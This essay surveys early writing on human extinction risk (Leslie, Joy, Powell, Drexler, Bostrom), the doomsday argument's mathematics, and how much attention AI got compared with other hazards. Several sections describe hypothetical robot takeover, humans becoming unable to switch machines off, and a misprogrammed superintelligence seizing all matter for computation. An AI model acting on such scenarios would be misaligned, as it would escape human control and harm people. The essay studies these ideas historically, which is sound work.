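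It is also odd that Powell lists the robots under "Willful self-destruction". In the usual plot, nobody intends the robots to revolt, so a takeover would be an accident, like the nanotechnology disaster that he lists among the human-triggered ones. The label fits the merger better, since people would choose to download their brains. But Powell may not have thought much about the groups, because mass insanity is in the same one and people don't choose that either.

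In a separate entry on alien invasion, Powell explains how a superior intelligence might kill us. He thinks a direct war with aliens is less likely than an encounter in which they barely notice us. They might want the hydrogen in our oceans as fuel and swat us aside like mosquitoes, or wreck the planet by accident during a huge construction project. Intelligent machines could do either without hating anyone. This is close to Moravec's idea that robots would squeeze people out while competing with one another for resources, but Powell does not apply his reasoning to robots.

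He also doesn't cite Leslie or Joy on robots in Discover, though both had written about machines replacing people. He mentions Leslie in the entry on war, for the idea of biological weapons that target one ethnic group, and Joy in the entry on nanotechnology, as somebody who worried about tiny machines as weapons.

Computer failure has almost disappeared from the list. Powell mentions accidental nuclear war but not how computers might start one. The millennium bug, which had passed nine months earlier, appears only as "Y2K mania", an example of apocalyptic thinking in the entry on divine intervention.

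At least one reader took the robots more seriously than Powell did. In *Doomsday scenarios*, Molloy (2000) copied two of the twenty entries, nanotechnology and robots, to the Extropians email list that September. He added no comment, and the email list's members are not a guide to what most readers noticed.

### How Joy got from Kurzweil to human extinction

Joy's essay appeared in April 2000, six months before the Discover list. He organised it around the people and books that had alarmed him.

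In the autumn of 1998, Bill Joy was sitting in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Ray Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Kurzweil then gave Joy part of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which Kurzweil predicted near immortality for people who merged with their technology.

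Joy was most troubled by a long quotation in the book about a world where machines do everything better than people. It describes two cases. In one, the machines make their own decisions. People gradually let them make more and more, because the results are better, until society is so complicated that switching off the machines "would amount to suicide". In the other, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else to work. The elite might kill everyone else, lower their birth rate until they die out, or look after them like domestic animals.

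Readers of Kurzweil's book learn only on the next page that the passage's author is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but reluctantly admitted that he saw some merit in the argument.

At about the same time, Joy found Moravec's *Robot*, which includes the passage about industries that drive prices beyond human reach. Moravec compares people to the marsupials that once lived in South America. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the two continents, mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems arrived from the north and eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. The comparison leaves out people's ability to pass laws, but Moravec addresses this in the next paragraph, which Joy also quotes, by proposing to tax the robot industries. Joy was not reassured,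 and understood Moravec to think that humans clearly face extinction.

Joy next flew to Los Angeles for dinner with his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis may have been right about how people would feel, but people can get used to things that are bad for them.

Joy, who knew a good deal about computer hardware, had expected chips to stop improving in about 2010, when they would reach physical limits. In 1999 a physicist told him that engineers would soon be able to use individual molecules in place of transistors, which convinced him that progress could continue for another 30 years. By 2030, he thought, computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. A millionfold increase is 20 doublings, or one every 18 months for 30 years. Joy thought this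 was enough to make an intelligent robot possible, and that it would then be "only a small step" to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself. He offered no separate reason to think that a fast enough computer would be intelligent, so his date is only as reliable as the forecasts by Moravec and Kurzweil that he used.

Bill Joy's most original argument came from his own work. He had spent his career trying to make software reliable, without much success, and concluded that engineers overestimate their ability to design things. He therefore doubted that a future with intelligent robots would turn out as well as Kurzweil hoped. Problems with software could also be a reason to expect intelligent machines later, as Vinge had suggested when he imagined software that never got much better.

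To show how great the danger was, Joy wrote that Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more. He cited Leslie's book in an endnote, and added that the figure would be substantially higher for anyone who accepted the doomsday argument. Joy did not say what period the estimate covered, though a 30 per cent risk over a decade would be far more alarming than over a thousand years. He also used the figure to answer a question about nuclear weapons and new technologies, whereas Leslie's estimate covered all causes, including natural ones. Joy then quoted Kurzweil, who was supposed to be the optimist, as saying that we have "a better than even chance of making it through", which would allow a risk of almost 50 per cent.

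Some of the people Joy talked to complained that none of this was new. Leslie, Moravec and Drexler had indeed published most of it years before. Joy replied that the published warnings had not necessarily reached people, and that knowing about a danger was no excuse for doing nothing.

### Why Joy grouped robots with genes and nanotechnology

Joy thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were all dangerous because they could produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but one engineered microbe or robot could become many. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that programs could also copy themselves out of control. At worst, those programs disabled a machine or a network, while microbes or robots could do damage in the physical world.

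Joy also thought that individuals and small groups would be able to use all three technologies. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least at first, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy expected the new technologies to need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so knowledge alone would be enough to use them. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were developing these technologies for profit, which would make the knowledge harder to contain than nuclear secrets in a government laboratory.

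Robots don't fit this group very well. A microbe can copy itself from whatever it finds in its host, but a robot needs motors, metal and computer chips to make another robot, and these come from mines and factories that a terrorist wouldn't have. In the passage Joy quotes from Moravec, the danger comes from entire industries, not from a few malicious people. Joy could have replied that a fully automated economy copies itself, because its robots would run the mines and factories that produce more robots. That would justify his claim about copying, but robots would still not be a weapon for small groups.

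Joy considered several ways to deal with all three technologies. He thought that people who moved into space might take their problems with them, and that defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as what they were meant to stop. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", meaning not developing the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Moravec and Vinge had argued that competition would make such restraint impossible. Joy agreed that commercial pressure was strong and that checking whether companies complied would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, but he did not think it was too late to try.

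### Drexler's replicators and grey goo

Joy's most vivid example of uncontrolled copying came from Drexler. *Engines of Creation* begins with the molecular machines in living cells. A ribosome reads instructions copied from the cell's DNA and builds a protein to match. Drexler took this as proof that engineers would be able to program tiny machines to build complicated molecules. A virus called the T4 phage injects its DNA into a bacterium and makes the cell's machinery produce more viruses. Drexler expected engineers eventually to build "assemblers", which would put products together from individual atoms and molecules, and an assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler.

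In the passage that Joy quotes, Drexler describes two ways grey goo might destroy the living world. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than 1980s solar cells might crowd out real plants and cover the world with inedible foliage. Or tough artificial "bacteria" that could feed on almost anything might blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust "in a matter of days".

The speed comes from repeated doubling. Suppose a machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and takes an hour to copy itself. After 40 hours there would be a trillion machines, weighing about a gram in total. After 100 hours they would weigh over a trillion tonnes, roughly the dry weight of everything alive on Earth. This assumes that every machine always has enough energy and the right atoms within reach. Real machines would take longer because they would get in one another's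 way and have to travel to find more of both.

Drexler's machines don't have to be grey or gooey. According to Joy, people who followed nanotechnology used the name "grey goo" to make the point that something that could destroy all life might be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass.

Drexler strongly supported nanotechnology, and he wrote that replicators might be impossible to stop "at least if we make no preparation". Powell quoted the words about dust but left out this condition. To prepare, Drexler had in mind a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of machines that would defend it against dangerous replicators. Joy objected that nothing could prevent such a system from attacking the biosphere itself, as a person's immune system can attack the body.

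### Whether anyone could build a machine that copies itself

In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a reply to Joy's essay, Toth-Fejel (2000) recalls that grey goo depressed him for months when he first read Drexler's book. He had written his master's thesis partly about self-replicating machines, and what he learned about them later made him less worried. Nobody had built one in the half century since John von Neumann described the first model, and Toth-Fejel thought it would be harder still to design one that could survive in the wild. He also thought that anyone who could build a machine that lived entirely on raw materials could fairly easily design it so that its copies never mutated.

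This is a strong objection because much of Joy's argument depends on self-replication. If machines cannot copy themselves, a nanotechnology accident would not multiply into many.

Joy's essay contains an answer to the point about difficulty. He wrote that the last step in developing a technology is not always as large and hard as it was for the atomic bomb. The breakthrough to uncontrolled copying might come suddenly, as the cloning of a mammal had seemed to. Joy could also have answered the point about mutation. A machine that could not mutate would be less likely to evolve its way out of its makers' rules, but grey goo could eat everything just by making perfect copies of itself. Also, a safe design protects people only if everyone uses it, and Joy was worried about terrorists who wouldn't.

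Toth-Fejel's objection is stronger against Joy's claim about small groups. If robotics laboratories had failed for fifty years, a terrorist was unlikely to succeed before them, although he might copy a design once someone else had made it work. Joy also thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not happened by 2020. Still, bacteria copy themselves from ordinary matter, so a long record of failure doesn't prove that engineers will never build tiny machines that do the same.

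### Takeover, replacement and self-replication

Robot takeover, replacement and self-replication are easy to confuse because all three end with machines in place of people. Asking why people couldn't switch the machines off helps to distinguish them.

In a robot takeover, machines with aims of their own would realise that people might interfere, and would seize control to prevent it. They would have to be intelligent, but they would not have to copy themselves, since a single machine that controlled enough weapons might be able to take over. A takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction, because the machines might have some use for living people. Powell describes a takeover in his first sentence and then drops the subject. Joy mentions a fictional example, the Borg, the partly robotic conquerors in *Star Trek*. Neither writer explains how real machines would take over.

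In a replacement scenario, people might be able to switch the machines off but choose not to. A company in Moravec's free market keeps its robots running because its competitors are running theirs. Someone who has moved into a mechanical body, as Minsky predicted, would be switching himself off. Toth-Fejel argued that the choice between people and machines was false, because anyone who understood intelligence well enough to build it could use the same knowledge to improve human minds. Joy thought that people who downloaded themselves into machines would probably not be human in any sense we understand, so he would have counted even a successful merger as a loss of humanity. Better forecasts of what machines can do would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what it means to be human.

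Uncontrolled self-replication would produce too many machines to find. Grey goo would not be following a plan and nobody wants it, but there might be trillions of copies by the time people noticed it.

Kaczynski's first case doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings. In it, people depend on machines a little more each year, until switching them off would do too much harm. He specifically denied that the machines would seize power or that people would deliberately hand it over. The machines would end up in control, as after a takeover, but there would have been no revolt to resist. Everybody might still be alive at that point, and Kaczynski thought it was impossible to guess what the machines would do next.

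The robot species that Joy feared could combine all of these dangers, since it would be intelligent, compete with people and make copies of itself. But an argument against one danger may not apply to the others. For example, Toth-Fejel's evidence that self-copying machines are hard to build is a good reason to worry less about grey goo, but it gives little reason to doubt Moravec's forecast, because ordinary factories could build the robots that put people out of work.

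## What the doomsday argument did to the estimates

Leslie at first put the risk of human extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, a "guesstimate" based on dangers such as nuclear war, runaway warming and computers. In February 1996 he put it at 40 per cent. He had raised the figure because of the doomsday argument, and did not report that any of the dangers behind his first estimate had become worse.

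The cosmologist Brandon Carter thought of the argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. Leslie was the first to explain it in print, in 1989, according to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, found it independently and published his version in *Nature* in 1993.

### The argument step by step

Leslie's article contains four premises:

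1. We should be reluctant to think our own position highly exceptional when we could easily believe that it is ordinary.
2. Because the population has grown so fast, roughly one in ten of all the humans ever born are alive today. If humanity ended soon, our place in the order of births would be fairly ordinary.
3. If humanity lasted for many more centuries at its present size, perhaps only one human in 10,000 would have lived when we do. If it colonised the galaxy, the figure might be less than one in ten million.
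4. A hypothesis gains weight when it makes what we observe more probable.

Leslie concludes that early extinction is more probable than we would think from the dangers alone. He credits Carter and Gott with seeing that this follows from Carter's anthropic principle, which concerns what observers should expect of their own place in the universe. If 100,000 civilisations of equal size will ever exist, and everyone in all of them believed they lived in the earliest, only about one person in 100,000 would be right.

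The fourth premise is the idea behind Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Reilly repeats one of Leslie's illustrations. You have entered a lottery, and you think it 98 per cent likely that 1,000 people entered and 2 per cent likely that only ten did. Your name is then among the first three drawn. The chance of that is 3 in 10 in the small lottery and 3 in 1,000 in the large one, so the odds on the small lottery rise a hundredfold, from 2:98 to 200:98, which is a probability of 67 per cent.

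In the doomsday argument, your birth rank (your place in the order of human births) takes the place of the draw. Suppose that N(soon) people will ever live if humanity ends soon, and N(late) if it lasts. If you were equally likely to have any rank, your chance of having your actual one is 1/N(soon) in the first case and 1/N(late) in the second. Bayes' rule then gives

P(soon | rank) ÷ P(late | rank) = [P(soon) ÷ P(late)] × [N(late) ÷ N(soon)].

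Your birth rank changes the odds between the two hypotheses because it is less improbable on one than on the other. Bostrom (1996) explains in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* that the improbability does not matter by itself. Every birth rank is improbable, including one in the exact middle of human history.

Gott's version needs no initial estimate of the dangers. He assumes that we are at a random point in humanity's history, so there is a 95 per cent chance that we are in neither the first nor the last fortieth of it. About 60 billion people have been born so far, so there is the same chance that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion are still to come. In *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), Bostrom objects that this ignores everything else we know. Gott had used the same method to predict how long Stonehenge would last, but a terrorist who had parked a truck full of explosives nearby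 would have good reason to make a different prediction. Leslie's version needs an initial probability, which he based on his survey of the dangers.

### How far Leslie moved

A risk of 5 per cent is odds of 5:95, and a risk of 40 per cent is odds of 40:60. To get from one to the other, Leslie must have multiplied the odds by

(40 ÷ 60) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) ≈ 12.7.

Leslie's book gives a lower figure for the risk. In a passage that Bracewell quotes, Leslie feels inclined to put humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". That leaves a risk of at least 30 per cent, so it does not strictly contradict the article. If he again started from 5 per cent, he multiplied the odds by about 8 to reach 30 per cent.

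It is not certain that Leslie's 30 per cent estimate took the doomsday argument into account. Joy, who quoted the figure, thought it did not, while Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, describes it as partly based on the argument. The article supports Bostrom's reading, because it puts Leslie's estimate without the argument at only 5 per cent, and Leslie's book came out just a month later.

Both multipliers are far smaller than those Leslie's premises imply. If, of all humans who ever live, one in ten is alive in our time under the first hypothesis and one in 10,000 under the second, the multiplier is 1,000. Bostrom gets the same number by comparing a total of 200 billion humans with 200 trillion.

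| Initial risk | Multiplier | Risk after the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.1 | 30% |
| 5% | 12.7 | 40% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 98% |
| 5% | 1,000,000 (galactic colonisation) | 99.998% |

A multiplier of 12.7 would make sense if humanity had a fairly short future even after escaping early extinction. If early extinction means a total of 100 billion births, survival would mean about 1.3 trillion. A population of 12 billion with 80-year lifespans would have about 150 million births a year and reach that total in roughly 8,000 years. Leslie was more hopeful. Mogensen, in *Doomsday rings twice*, quotes his view that if humanity got through the next century and a half, it would have an excellent chance of lasting "for very many further millennia".

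### Leslie's reason for a smaller shift

Leslie thought the argument was weaker if the world is indeterministic, meaning that the present does not settle the future. In that case there may not yet be a fact about how many humans will ever live.

Franceschi (2009), in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, shows why this matters with an urn of ten numbered balls, to which somebody may or may not add 990 more tomorrow. You draw a ball today and get number 5. You were bound to get one of the first ten either way, so you can't learn anything about the final number of balls from the draw. If people who are not yet born are like balls that are not yet in the urn, we can't learn anything from our birth ranks about how many of them there will be.

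In 1993 Leslie had described this as potentially a much stronger objection than others, and he never dismissed it. Leslie (1997), in *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument*, admitted that indeterminism weakened the argument but maintained that it could still be a reason not to treat a long future as practically certain. In his 1999 abstract, he recommended "a weakened form" of the argument because the world is probably indeterministic. Leslie (2008), in *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument*, went further and accepted that in an indeterministic world the argument might not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion at all.

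This is probably why Leslie stopped at 40 per cent, although the article does not mention indeterminism or otherwise explain the figure. A weighted average with 38 per cent on the full shift and 62 per cent on no shift gives about 40 per cent, and putting 27 per cent on the full shift gives about 30. Leslie published no such weights, so his figures look like judgements made with the argument in mind rather than results calculated from it. Bostrom does not accept that indeterminism weakens the argument.

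### What happens to the separate hazards

Suppose, purely for illustration, that Leslie's 5 per cent had consisted of a 4 per cent risk from nuclear war and a 1 per cent risk that computers would replace everyone. Suppose also that either would end humanity after about 100 billion births. The argument multiplies both by 12.7 relative to long survival:

| Outcome | Before | Relative weight after | Probability after |
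|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 4 × 12.7 = 50.7 | 32% |
| Replacement by computers | 1% | 1 × 12.7 = 12.7 | 8% |
| Long survival | 95% | 95 | 60% |

The doomsday argument raises the total risk of extinction from 5 to 40 per cent, but nuclear war is still four times as likely as replacement by computers. The argument therefore gave Leslie no reason to rank computers higher or lower among the dangers.

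Timing makes a small difference, because the doomsday argument raises a hazard's probability more if the hazard strikes after fewer births. At 150 million births a year, the total number of people ever born would grow from 60 billion now to 135 billion in five centuries. Within Leslie's period, the argument therefore couldn't raise one hazard's probability relative to another's by more than a factor of about 2.3. Leslie thought computers were a nearer danger than grey goo, so the argument would raise their probability slightly more.

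The calculation has to cover all the hazards at once. Reilly suggests that a danger we might dismiss at 1 or 2 per cent would grow as the probability of the small lottery did. But if two separate hazards each grew from 2 to 67 per cent, the chance that either would end humanity would be 134 per cent, which is impossible. Calculating them together with the same multiplier of 100 gives about 40 per cent for each hazard and 19 per cent for survival.

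Leslie seems to have noticed a problem of this kind. Bracewell quotes him as saying that he did not combine the separate risks because the total "cannot possibly exceed 100 per cent". Bracewell was right to object, because the total can exceed 100 per cent only if the risks are added, which is the wrong way to combine them. If ten independent hazards each have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity's chance of escaping all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so the total risk is about 65 per cent.

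The actuarial methods that Bracewell recommended would not have fixed the estimate, though, because actuaries rely on records of millions of deaths and Leslie had no records of human extinction. Many of his hazards also depend on one another, since a war could spread disease and an environmental collapse could start a war. He could have published rough figures for each danger and let readers disagree with them.

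### Whether machine successors would count

In the example, the count ends when computers replace humans. That is correct only if the computers are outside what philosophers call the reference class, the group of observers among whom we should consider our own position typical or untypical.

If the machines do belong to the reference class, and 100 trillion of them will eventually exist, replacement means a very long future in which we are extraordinarily early, so the argument counts against it. With the other figures unchanged, including the machines lowers the probability of replacement from 1 per cent to less than a hundredth of 1 per cent, whereas excluding them raises it to 8 per cent.

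Leslie doubted that computers would ever be conscious. If they never are, they will not be observers, and their replacing us would be doom in the fullest sense. If they do become conscious, he thought we could define the group we are counting however we like, depending on what we want to know. Someone who draws a red ball from an urn can use it to estimate the number of red balls, or of red and green balls together. Similarly, Leslie thought it was fine either to count descendants with "godlike intelligence" as human or to exclude them.

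Leslie also thought the choice made little practical difference for the next few centuries, because people were unlikely to transfer human thought to machines in a way that led anyone to call the machines human. Bostrom replied that many who had thought seriously about the subject, including Moravec and Minsky, expected machines with human-level thought within about fifty years. Leslie's remark is also in tension with his article, which reports that AI researchers often expected computers to overtake us during the coming century, though the two don't contradict each other, since a computer could overtake us without inheriting anybody's thoughts.

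Bostrom's more serious objection to free choice of the reference class was that different classes can give different probabilities for the same event. If you count only people born on the same day as you or later, you are among the very first members of the class, and should apparently expect the world to end almost at once. Leslie, using a suggestion from Carter, answered that the initial probability of humanity ending in the week of your birth is so tiny that no alarming conclusion follows. Bostrom's counterexample is the class of people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose you are sure that this class and humanity will end together, and you think there is a 25 per cent chance that this will happen before 2100. The argument revises that figure to one probability if you count all humans and another if you count only this class. Leslie's answer cannot remove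 the difference, because both calculations start from the same initial probability.

The argument is therefore of little use for predicting what intelligent machines will do to us. If only biological humans count, it raises the probability that biological humanity will end early, but it gives no way to tell whether the cause would be a nuclear war or a voluntary move into mechanical bodies. Bostrom, like Hanson, points out that our successors might belong in a different class. Franceschi calls a similar outcome, in which a more advanced human subspecies succeeds ours, "reassuring". Leslie would presumably have asked first whether the successors were conscious.

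Even for biological humans, the argument limits the number of births, not the number of years. In *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, Carter (2004) offered a gradual decline in population as the more optimistic alternative to a catastrophe. A small population, or one whose members lived for thousands of years, could last a very long time without adding many births.

### Objections and Leslie's replies

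An ancient Roman could have used the same argument to conclude that humanity would end soon, since a long future would make him unusually early among humans, and he would have been wrong. Leslie replied that the Roman's position was in fact unusual, and that the population explosion has changed the odds since then. His reply is reasonable, within limits, because a rule that misleads a few early people can still be right for most people who use it.

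Mark Greenberg pressed the point harder in *Apocalypse not just now*, his 1999 review of Leslie's book in the London Review of Books. Evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis, he argued, only if some other observation would have lowered it. People who consider their own birth rank always find that humanity has not yet ended, so they always reach the gloomy conclusion. Bostrom's 1996 paper answers this with a thought experiment that Leslie also discusses, in which someone wakes in a sealed room with no idea of their birth rank. If they then learned that it was 500 billion, they would know that humanity had not ended at 100 billion, so learning that it was 60 billion must make that smaller total more likely. Nobody has ever been in that room, and the disagreement is over whether we should reason as though we had been. By 2002 Bostrom regarded this as a gap that defenders of the argument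 had not closed.

In *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994), Kopf, Krtouš and Page assume that your chance of existing at all is proportional to the number of people who will ever live. A humanity ten times as large is then ten times as likely to include you, but if it does, you are only a tenth as likely to have your particular birth rank. The two effects cancel exactly, so Leslie's estimate stays at 5 per cent.

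Leslie replied that it seemed wrong to treat ourselves as if we had once been "immaterial souls" hoping for bodies. Bostrom tests this with a coin that God tosses once, creating ten people if it lands heads and one if it lands tails. If you find that you exist, heads is ten times as likely as tails under the assumption that Kopf and colleagues make. Leslie thought the chances were still even, because people whom God never created cannot notice their bad luck. He agreed that if God tossed the coin many times, most people would exist because a toss landed heads.

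Both positions have problems. The assumption that cancels the doomsday argument also favours any theory in which the universe contains more observers, even without other evidence for that theory. Leslie's position depends on whether anyone exists besides the people the coin creates. Bostrom shows that if a thousand others exist anyway, and you learn that you are one of the coin's people, heads becomes about ten times as likely as tails. The strength of the doomsday argument may therefore depend on how many intelligent aliens there are, which Leslie had no way of knowing.

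One objection to the doomsday argument is that nobody picked us at random. A numbered ball is good evidence of how many balls an urn holds only if every ball was equally likely to be drawn. Greenberg adds that the ball must also be one that would have been in the urn had it held fewer balls. He argues that these two conditions conflict in the human case. If you could have had any rank among trillions of people, you might not have existed in a smaller humanity. If you were bound to be among the first 100 billion, your rank is equally likely however many people come later. In a public exchange with Greenberg, Leslie answered that we need consider only the actual course of history, in which a huge future population would still make us exceptionally early. Greenberg thought this begged the question, since being early is improbable only if we could have been late. *An empirical critique of two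 versions of the doomsday argument* (Sober 2003) treats random sampling as an empirical claim and concludes that it fails the tests.

Greenberg's objection is the most damaging to Leslie's version, because our having a random rank would make sense only if we were somehow waiting to be born, and Leslie rejected that assumption. He kept defending the argument but claimed less for it. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, Leslie (2010) called its application "controversial" and concluded only that humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy could not be high. For readers who reject the argument altogether, his estimate remains the original 5 per cent.

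## How much attention AI got beside other hazards

Leslie did not divide his 5 per cent among the separate dangers, so readers have to judge how seriously he took computers from other signs, such as how much he wrote about them. Although few people worried about artificial intelligence in the 1990s, the early lists gave it more than a brief mention. Leslie's 1996 article has more about computers than about nuclear war, and the Discover list has more about robots than about most other hazards. But these writers gave relatively little evidence for the danger and proposed relatively few remedies, and officials paid it relatively little attention.

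### Words per hazard

The table gives a hand count for both lists. Each passage counts towards the hazard it is mainly about. The count leaves out headings, introductions and the doomsday argument.

| Hazard | Words in the 1996 article | Share | Words in the Discover list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 262 | 26% | 616 (three entries) | 15% |
| Physics experiments | 240 | 24% | 221 | 5% |
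| Computers or robots | 110 | 11% | 242 | 6% |
| Bad philosophy | 93 | 9% | none | – |
| Biological weapons | 61 | 6% | 101 | 2% |
| Disease | 60 | 6% | 231 | 5% |
| Nanotechnology | 57 | 6% | 181 | 4% |
| Genetic engineering | 45 | 5% | 162 | 4% |
| Nuclear war | 43 | 4% | 72 | 2% |
| Dangers from space | 28 | 3% | 1,008 (four entries) | 24% |
| Everything else | none | – | 1,378 (seven entries) | 33% |

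In Leslie's article, computers come third of ten. They get more words than nuclear and biological weapons together, but less than half as many as either environmental damage or physics experiments.

The order depends on how one groups the hazards. Leslie's book lists ozone loss, greenhouse warming and pollution as separate risks, and the article gives warming 100 words and ozone loss 61. The physics passage covers two disasters, with 114 words on the collapse of the vacuum and 107 on quark matter. If these hazards are counted separately, every environmental hazard gets fewer words than computers, and only the vacuum disaster gets more, by four words.

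But "computers" is a mixed group too. Leslie devotes 11 words to the control of nuclear weapons, 11 to information systems and 71 to artificial intelligence, and the other 17 introduce the subject. AI alone gets fewer words than either physics disaster, greenhouse warming or bad philosophy, but more than nuclear war. The table leaves out the sentence in which Leslie doubts that computers would be conscious, because it belongs equally to computers and philosophy. Including it would add 31 words to AI's total.

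Leslie probably wrote so little about nuclear war because his readers already understood it, and an unfamiliar danger needs more words even if the writer thinks it less likely. He could mention the bombs, the danger of an accident and the spread of weapons to poor nations without explaining them. Few readers would have heard of a vacuum disaster, so he had to explain that space might contain a field, that the field might be like a ball trapped in a hollow, and what would happen if an accelerator knocked the ball out.

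In Discover, the entry on robots is 242 words long, which ties it with alien invasion as the fourth longest of twenty. The average is 211 words, and only asteroids (277), gamma-ray bursts (266) and ecosystem collapse (244) get more. But all the entries are between 153 and 277 words long, presumably because the magazine wanted them to look alike on the page, so small differences in length mean very little. Powell also used 79 of the 242 words on virtual reality, more than twice as many as he used on the robot takeover in the entry's title.

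### Leslie's book and its reviewers

The book divides its space differently from the article. Its first chapter covers only the seven well-recognised risks, while its second covers computers and up to fifteen other entries. Unless the second chapter is much longer than the first, an average entry there gets less than half as much space as a well-recognised risk.

Leslie gives the doomsday argument, which is about probability, far more space than any single hazard. The philosopher Antony Flew, whom Smith quotes in the notes to his review, observed that Leslie spent most of two chapters defending it. That is about as many chapters as Leslie gave to his entire survey of dangers.

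Descriptions of Leslie's book seldom mentioned computers as a cause of extinction. The publisher's summary lists nuclear war, holes in the ozone layer, disease, genetic engineering, asteroids and supernovas. Allemang's review in Quill and Quire adds overpopulation, black-hole explosions and nanotechnology. He mentions false alarms in military detection systems, but as an example of Leslie's research. Reilly, reviewing the book on benespen, thought vacuum collapse was the most intriguing technological danger, although he was fairly sure it was imaginary. He noted that it frightened some people enough to picket Fermilab, a physics laboratory in Illinois, and demand the closure of an accelerator.

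These summaries are short, and their writers naturally picked familiar or spectacular dangers rather than a computer that gradually makes people unnecessary. Still, the summaries suggest that Leslie's first readers paid even less attention to his computer entry than he did.

### Evidence, dates and remedies

The passage on computers in Leslie's article contains less evidence than its length suggests. For the environment, he gives figures, such as his claim that methane warms the planet about 30 times as much as carbon dioxide, molecule for molecule. For disease, he cites the example of Australian rabbits. For physics experiments, he has no past disaster to cite, but he answers a counterargument about cosmic rays. For artificial intelligence, he reports only what unnamed researchers expected and wanted.

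Discover's entry on robots names two experts, Moravec and Minsky, while most entries name one or none. That makes it look better supported, but both were predicting the success of their own field. Powell could write that a comet fragment exploded over Siberia in 1908 and that an object more than half a mile wide hits the Earth about every 250,000 years, but nobody could give a comparable rate for robot takeovers. The same is true of nanotechnology and physics disasters, and of any danger from a technology that does not yet exist.

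Neither list gives a separate probability for AI, but Leslie's rough dates make it the nearest of the three most speculative technologies. Researchers expected computers to overtake people within a century, while physicists might need two centuries to reach dangerous energies, and grey goo was two or three centuries away.

Leslie proposed no remedy for computers in the article. For ozone loss and warming, he pointed to limits on the gases responsible, though governments were finding these hard to agree on. He told people who wanted machines to replace humanity that their philosophy was bad. That might help if the danger came from enthusiasts who could change their minds, but it would do nothing about a faulty warning system or a machine already trying to replace us. Powell offered no remedy for robots either, though he offered few for anything else. Joy did propose one, as his essay largely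 argued for giving up dangerous research.

### The Brookhaven review

Physics experiments provide the clearest contrast with AI in official attention. In 1999 the Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine on Long Island that smashes the nuclei of heavy atoms together. The collider had set off fears in newspapers that it could create a black hole. According to Powell, the laboratory's panel of physicists considered this danger, along with quark matter and a collapse of the vacuum, and rejected all three.

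Robert Jaffe and his colleagues published their review in a leading physics journal in 2000. The bibliography of *Extinction, Human* lists it as sixteen pages long. Powell compared it to LA-602, a once-secret American report that explained why an atomic bomb would almost certainly not set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists therefore had a precedent for checking whether an experiment might destroy the world.

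The catalogues mention no such review of artificial intelligence, but this does not show that scientists had compared the two dangers and found AI the smaller one. Brookhaven had a particular machine, a date for switching it on and a director who could delay it. The physicists also had evidence from cosmic rays, which had been colliding at higher energies for billions of years without destroying anything nearby. A panel on AI would have had no similar evidence from nature and no superhuman machine to inspect. Moravec expected the robots of the next decade to be about as clever as reptiles.

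A panel could still have examined whether Good's intelligence explosion was plausible, which signs would show that it was approaching and who should watch for them. The Brookhaven review is an example of how people could respond to a danger that almost everyone considered remote.

Computer failure, the one danger Leslie put under "computers" that required no intelligence in the machine, had been the subject of public inquiries long before. Hart and Goldwater investigated the false missile alerts for the Senate in 1980, and government auditors followed in 1981.

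Nuclear weapons were the subject of permanent organisations as well as inquiries. Beard and Torres describe how scientists from the wartime bomb project founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945 and two years later created its Doomsday Clock, which shows how close they think the world is to destruction. The Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists discussed arms control, began in 1957. Powell's list in Discover gave nuclear weapons less than a third as many words as robots, but the only website it recommended at the end was the one for the Doomsday Clock.

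### Bostrom's 2002 paper

Bostrom gave AI its own entry, "Badly programmed superintelligence", and explained how it might kill everyone. In his example, people ask the first superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem. Getting more computing power should be only a means to that end, but because of a mistake by its makers, the machine treats it as its highest aim. It then turns all the matter in the solar system, including the person who asked the question, into a giant calculating device.

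The machine in this example doesn't hate people or compete with them for jobs, and it needn't be conscious. Bostrom's entry states as a condition, without arguing for it, that the machine is powerful enough to achieve its goals. Beard and Torres trace the idea behind the example to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher. Leslie had written that computers might soon be working towards our replacement but didn't explain why they would, whereas Bostrom's example gives a mistake in the machine's goals as the reason.

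Bostrom ranked eleven sudden causes of extinction, which he called "bangs", roughly by how probable he thought they were. He meant the order to start a discussion and made no firm claims for it. Superintelligence came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. Physics disasters came eighth, asteroids and comets tenth, and runaway warming last.

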